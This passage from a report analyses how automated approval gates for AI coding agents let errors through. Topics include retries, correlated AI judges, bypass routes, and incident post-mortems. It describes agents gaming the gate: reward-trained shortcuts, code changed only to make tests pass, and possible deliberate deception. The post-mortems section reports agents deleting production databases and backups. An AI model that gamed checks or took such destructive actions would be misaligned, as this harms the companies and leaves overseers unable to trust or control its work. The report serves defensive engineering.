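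When harms are rare, a trial needs many changes to detect an increase. In the safest half of Meta's 2023 changes, about 4 in 10,000 caused an incident. If ending review doubled that rate, a trial would need about 59,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. RADAR handled that many in five days at its peak, but Vercel, with about 400 pull requests a week, would need more than five years. Vercel could detect a doubling of its usual 1.7% revert rate in about seven weeks, but that rate includes only faults that somebody noticed.

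People can also notice errors at different rates in the two groups, since they have read one set of changes and not the other. The company should have auditors examine a sample from each group without telling them which group a change came from.

Choosing at random which loan applications or benefit claims are decided automatically may be unacceptable. D'Amour describes an alternative by Ben-Michael and colleagues, in which a person makes every decision and only the AI's advice is given at random. The trial gives a single estimate of how much the advice changes the accuracy of decisions, but only a range for how accurate the AI would be alone. That range is narrower than the one obtained by comparing the AI separately with the decisions made with advice or those made without it.

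### New models, new proposals and new incentives

All these results describe the period in which the company collected them, and they may no longer hold once it changes the model behind the gate. When Yang and colleagues tested nine models on the same 143 out-of-scope actions using a common procedure, miss rates ranged from 29% to 87%. With the results of earlier commands and details of the targets added, Claude Sonnet 5's miss rate fell from 80% to 56%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 36% to 53%. A design tuned for one model may therefore do harm with the next, even if the next model is generally stronger.

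The proposals change when the agent gets a new model, or when a team starts using it for infrastructure as well as tests. If a company begins to reward engineers for the number of merged changes, the engineers have a reason to split large changes into pieces that fit an automatically approved class, and the class fills up with changes unlike those in the trial.

Croatian laboratories are supposed to recheck the system after any change to the rules or the analysis and, at first, at least once a year even if nothing has changed. The Chinese standard that Jin and colleagues cite requires a yearly check covering at least ten working days or 5,000 reports. A yearly check is too infrequent for coding agents, whose models change every few months. A company could keep a set of labelled proposals that nobody uses for tuning, test the gate on them at every update, and then put the gate back into silent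 mode for a few days before restoring automatic approval. It should also ask its vendor for notice of updates, or stay on a fixed version, because it can't retest after a change it doesn't know about.

Testing the gate on the same labelled set can show whether the gate has changed, but not whether the agents' proposals have. Audits can show changes in the proposals, but slowly. The reviewers' queue often gives an earlier warning, because the gate escalates more proposals when more of them are bad. But if the gate gives the new bad proposals good scores, escalations will hardly increase, and the company will have to wait for the audits.

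## How errors get through automated approval

A company can't tell from the average error rate in tests and audits whether errors arrive singly or in clusters. Suppose a gate approves 25,000 changes a day, and an average of 50 of them, or 0.2%, are bad. If the errors are unrelated, the daily number will nearly always stay between 30 and 70. A second gate handles the same volume and approves no bad changes on 99 days out of 100, but on the other day it approves 2,000 from one faulty source. It averages only 20 bad approvals a day, or 0.08%, so it looks better. But 2,000 related faults in one day could do far more damage than the same number spread over months.

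Several ordinary features of automated approval make errors cluster or multiply.

### A second and third try

A coding agent usually tries again after a refusal, and each try gives the gate another chance to make a mistake. If the gate misses a share $m$ of bad proposals and the tries are independent, a bad proposal gets through within $k$ tries with probability

$$1-(1-m)^k.$$

If an approval gate misses 10% of bad proposals and each try is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 27% over three tries and 65% over ten. Stopping a coding agent after three blocks in a row doesn't prevent this, because the agent still gets three tries. To keep the total chance at 10% over three tries, the gate could miss only about 3.5% on each.

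Resubmitting an identical proposal to a gate made of fixed rules achieves nothing, because the verdict is the same every time. A language model can give different verdicts on the same action, as Claude Code's classifier did in repeated tests. For identical proposals, the total therefore lies between 10% and 27%. The total can be higher for revised proposals, because the agent can use the gate's objection to revise them. If the objection is a failing test, the agent may fix the fault, or it may change the code just enough to make the test pass.

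RADAR does not automatically approve human-written changes that were previously rejected. Adams and colleagues list no such rule for individual AI-written changes, although a runbook needs a low rejection rate to stay eligible. A company could go further by linking each revision to the original proposal and sending it to a person after one refusal on safety grounds. Failed builds needn't count as refusals, since retrying is the normal way to fix them. The company should also measure the miss rate per task, because a rate per attempt doesn't account for retries.

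### Checks that miss the same faults

A second check adds little if it misses the same faults as the first. When two checks each have a miss rate of $m$ and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, the share of bad proposals that passes both is

$$m^2+\rho\,m(1-m).$$

Two checks that each miss 10% jointly miss 1% if their errors are unrelated, but 5.5% if the errors correlate at 0.5.

Correlations of roughly that size do occur. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges labelled the same 1,000 items, and the correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where chance alone would have produced fewer than one. About half of these shared mistakes were of one kind, in which the judges labelled something a contradiction when it wasn't. If $k$ judges are equally correlated, they are worth

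$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent votes, which is about 2.2 for this panel. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise the number above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6.

Shared errors matter even more between an agent and the model that reviews its work. Suppose each is wrong in 10% of cases, and their errors correlate at 0.5. Both are then wrong in 5.5% of cases, so the reviewer misses 55% of the agent's mistakes even though it is right 90% of the time overall. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), AI judges marked wrong answers as right when the judges agreed with them. Each judge therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider.

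Checking one model's judgments with a different kind of model may not catch many more errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models such as Jev. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, and passing cases from one kind of judge to the other helped little. Some of the shared errors may come from unstated grading conventions or disagreement among the human raters, rather than from the judges themselves.

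Combining checks that use different evidence is safer, such as a model that reads the code, a test that runs it and a rule about which files it may change. Checks can also miss the same error when they lack the same information. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every later turn, which made the agent forgetful.

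According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug got past several human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and the staff's own use of the product. When Anthropic later reran its AI reviewer on the change with access to the other relevant codebases, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 didn't. This was only one bug, and the company already knew about it, but the result suggests that AI reviewers need both a capable model and enough context.

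A company can measure how much its checks overlap by running all of them on the same labelled bad proposals and counting the ones that pass every check.

### The validator that let CrowdStrike's faulty file through

The best-documented case of a shared blind spot comes from ordinary software. In February 2024, CrowdStrike, which sells security software that runs on its customers' computers, added a type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the code that fed these rules supplied only 20 values. The validator, which checked new rules before release, also assumed there would be 21 values.

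According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), nobody noticed the missing value because all 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches any value, so the software never looked for the one that was missing. The first four rules that CrowdStrike released also had a wildcard there, and they worked as expected.

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a new rule to all customers at once after its validator passed it. The rule required a specific value in the 21st field, and Windows computers that received it crashed when CrowdStrike's software tried to read a value that didn't exist. Ten days later, about 99% of the software's Windows installations were back online.

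CrowdStrike's *Falcon Content Update Preliminary Post Incident Report* attributes the release partly to trust in the validator and in the earlier successful releases. But those releases had tested only the other 20 fields. An approval gate's clean record is similarly weak evidence for a new proposal that depends on something none of the earlier ones used.

CrowdStrike has since added a check on the number of fields, tests that use specific values in every field, and a staged release for each new rule. The first two fix this particular fault. The staged release also limits the damage from faults that nobody has thought to test for.

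### More approvals, more faults to trace

At a constant error rate, more approvals mean more bad ones. If agents double the number of changes, the gate has to halve its error rate to stay at 50 bad approvals a day. RADAR reviewed 25,000 changes a day at its peak, and overall it landed about 62% of the changes it reviewed. If it landed the same share on a peak day, the hypothetical error rate of 0.2% would mean about 31 bad approvals that day.

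Faults accumulate when new ones appear faster than people can find and repair them. If 50 appear each day, engineers who can fix 60 a day will keep up. If they can fix only 40, about 900 unrepaired faults will build up in three months, and agents will be writing new code on top of them.

A high volume of changes also makes each fault harder to trace. At 25,000 changes a day, about 170 land every ten minutes, so a fault that appears ten minutes after the change that caused it has about 170 possible causes. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that it can be difficult to identify which change caused an incident when several land close together.

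Daily limits on each source reduce clusters of bad changes from a single source. With a limit of 100, the faulty source in the opening example could have added at most 100 bad changes that day instead of 2,000. But if 50 sources use the same AI model and an update makes the model worse, a limit of 100 for each source still allows 5,000 bad changes a day. A company therefore also needs a limit on the total number of changes from each model, and a rule that pauses approvals if reverts suddenly rise.

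### Training an agent to pass the gate

A gate can approve bad proposals more often when an agent is rewarded for getting its proposals approved. The gate in the earlier example received 10,000 proposals, of which 100 were bad, and approved 10 of the bad ones. If the company then trains the agent on which of its proposals passed, the training discourages the 90 bad proposals that the gate caught but rewards the 10 it missed as much as good work.

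If the training works perfectly, the agent stops making the 90 kinds of mistake that the gate can detect. Escalations fall and overall quality improves, but the gate now misses all the remaining bad proposals, and the company approves as many bad changes as before.

Training an agent on approved work can also increase the number of errors that get through. On hard tasks, a flawed shortcut may pass more often than an honest attempt. Suppose it passes twice as often, and each round of training shifts the agent's output in proportion to what passed. A shortcut that starts as 1% of the agent's work would then make up 56% after seven rounds.

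Errors are also more likely to get through when an agent writes several versions of a change and submits the one that the gate scores highest. Suppose 1% of versions have a fault that makes the gate score them higher than any sound version. The chance that the submitted version has such a fault is 1% with one version, 9.6% with ten and 39% with fifty.

These are toy models, and there is little direct evidence from approval gates in use. But the finding that AI judges overrate related models is consistent with their results. A company that used such a judge to choose its coding agent would tend to pick one that shared the judge's mistakes.

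The remedy is to keep at least one check out of both training and selection, and to audit a random sample of approvals. If the agent's pass rate at the approval gate rises but its results on the separate check don't improve, it has probably only got better at passing the gate. An agent could also deceive the gate deliberately, and error rates measured on unintentional mistakes would then be a poor guide to how many errors get through.

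### Changes that are harmless on their own

Suppose one agent removes a permission check from a web page because the server makes the same check. Later that day, another agent removes the server's check because the page makes it. An approval gate that compares each change with the code from that morning could reasonably approve both, which would leave the data unprotected.

The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of changes. Among $n$ changes there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so 100 changes a day make 4,950 pairs and 25,000 make about 312 million. If one pair in ten million conflicted, a rate made up for illustration, a company with 100 changes a day would have a conflict about once every five and a half years, and a company with 25,000 would have about 31 a day. Most changes in a large codebase touch unrelated parts, but ten times as many changes still make about a hundred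 times as many pairs.

Testing each change together with all previously approved changes would catch many of these conflicts, including the missing permission check. Combinations that depend on conditions in use are much harder to test for. On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email and office services failed for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect exposed by three conditions occurring together: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the email gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Without the defect, Microsoft's systems would normally have handled all three.

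*Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the defect arrived in a July update. The update passed its load tests because they focused on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the problem was worse on machines with more cores. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which failed the same way. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

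### Routes around the gate

An approval gate can't stop a bad proposal that bypasses it. If 5% of bad proposals bypass a gate that misses 10% of the rest, the overall miss rate is 14.5%. Sending every proposal through the gate would lower that rate to 10%. Halving the gate's own miss rate instead would probably be much harder, and would lower the overall rate only slightly further, to 9.75%.

Some errors get through because of deliberate exemptions, like the one that lets file edits skip Claude Code's classifier, and others because settings were left at their defaults. *AI Agent Governance* (Mikhalev, 2026) tests a command that the code-hosting service GitHub documents for merging software updates automatically. The command waits for checks only if the project has marked them as required, and by default none are.

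In a test project with one check that always failed, the command merged the change within two seconds. After Mikhalev made the check compulsory, the same command waited and nothing merged. GitHub's documentation advises users to require checks, but someone who copies only the command can easily believe that a failing check will block the merge.

People also bypass automated checks while fixing other problems. *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) describes an outage on October 9, 2025, of a Microsoft service that directs internet traffic to customers' applications. The service's protection system had correctly blocked an incompatible configuration, but engineers bypassed the system during a manual cleanup. The configuration then spread and caused faults, mainly in Europe and Africa. Microsoft now requires cleanup work to go through the same checks as any other change.

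Errors can also get through when a paused process restarts. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes operating-system updates that resumed after a pause on many network gateways at once instead of in stages, and it lists a planned fix.

A company can find routes that bypass the gate by comparing the list of changes that took effect with the gate's log of approvals. Any change that took effect without a logged approval went around the gate. Like Mikhalev, the company can also test every route with a harmless change that should fail. This can reveal a gap before a real fault gets through.

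### Post-mortems from 2025 and 2026

Official post-mortems from these two years don't seem to include a clear case of a gate automatically approving AI-generated work that contained a serious fault. They do describe similar failures in other automated systems.

| Incident | How the fault got through | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | New code lacked proper error handling and a feature flag (a setting for introducing it gradually), and a faulty policy reached every region within seconds | None reported |
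| Azure Front Door, October 9, 2025 | Engineers bypassed the protection system | None reported |
| AWS, October 2025 | Two copies of an automated program interfered with each other | None, according to the published cause |
| Azure Front Door, October 29, 2025 | The fault appeared only after every health check had passed | None reported |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | Human and automated reviews all missed a bug | AI reviewers were among the checks |
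| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Load tests focused on weaker machines | Microsoft ruled out AI agents |

Willison (2025) quotes Google's account of the first incident. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that in the AWS case, one copy of the program applied an old plan for the service's internet addresses, and another copy then deleted that plan as outdated, which removed the live address. Hall (2026) warns in *AI code quality* that blaming every outage on AI hides what specifically caused each one.

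The Claude Code bug comes closest to a failure of automatic approval, but people reviewed the change too, and Anthropic doesn't say whether an AI system wrote it.

Incidents where an agent destroys data directly belong in a separate group. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) mentions two. In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's production database during a code freeze. In April 2026, another agent deleted a startup's production database and all its backups in nine seconds. Woodruff doesn't say what gate, if any, either company had, so these cases show how much damage an agent can do but not how often gates fail.

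AI's role in incidents at Amazon is disputed. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that an internal briefing linked a series of incidents to AI-assisted changes. Junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Woodruff notes that Amazon later denied that AI-written code had caused any of its March outages. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Assisted DevOps Under Spotlight After Amazon Cloud Disruption* describes an AWS disruption in which it remained unclear whether the fault lay with the AI's recommendation or with the engineers' approval of it. Under either explanation, the approval would not have been automatic.

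Industry data doesn't show how much harm unreviewed changes do. paddo cites telemetry from 22,000 developers, in which changes merged without any review rose by 31.3%. It also cites a survey of 200 engineering leaders, 78% of whom reported more incidents traceable to AI-generated code. As paddo points out, neither source tracks individual changes from review to failure.

The lack of a clear case is only mildly reassuring, because companies seldom disclose who or what wrote and approved a faulty change, and they rarely publish post-mortems for small faults.

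### What staged release and rollback can't stop

Companies that approve changes automatically usually rely on other safeguards to contain the bad ones.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Faults that appear quickly among the first users | Delayed faults, rare conditions and harm that nobody measures |
| Rollback | Further harm from a recent change that engineers have identified | Old defects and actions with no undo |
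| Volume limits | A burst of bad changes from one source | One very harmful change, or a fault that many sources share |
| Independent checks | Faults that at least one check can detect | Faults that every check lacks the information to detect |

Staged release would probably have limited CrowdStrike's outage to a small group of customers, because the computers crashed soon after they received the rule. Automatic rollback also works well when a fault is immediately visible. According to paddo, Stripe released its payments software 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases, while keeping reliability above 99.999%. Stripe hasn't said how many of the rollbacks were false alarms.

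The first stage can easily be too small to reveal a rare fault. If a fault affects only the 1 in 1,000 customers who use a particular setting, a first stage of 100 randomly chosen customers has about a 10% chance of including any of them. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 3,000 customers.

A stage can also be too short. In the Azure outage of October 29, the faulty configuration passed the health check at every stage because the crash came later, during a background cleanup. Microsoft has since made that cleanup finish before the health check, so such faults appear within ten seconds. It also added more stages and longer waits, so a configuration now takes about 45 minutes to reach every site, up from 5–10. No practical waiting period would have exposed the Microsoft 365 defect, which lay dormant for more than three months.

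Some harms don't appear in the measurements. A change that makes an AI product slightly worse may cause no crashes and show up only in customer complaints weeks later. Anthropic began looking into complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

Rollback depends on the change being recent. By November, Microsoft couldn't quickly undo its July update with its usual tools, so engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour. Traffic that had built up during the outage also kept overwhelming servers as they came back online.

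Rollback also can't recall an email or a payment, so an agent's proposal to send one should face a stricter check beforehand. Rollback fails too if a change has deleted a database column that the previous version of the software still needs. To avoid that, paddo recommends adding the new structure first and keeping the old one working until nobody needs to return to the previous version.

Rollback also requires a good copy to restore. On October 29, the faulty Azure configuration had already replaced the "last known good" version by the time servers began to crash. The startup's agent had deleted the backups along with the database. A company should keep several older copies where neither the agent nor the release system can change them, and regularly test that it can restore them.
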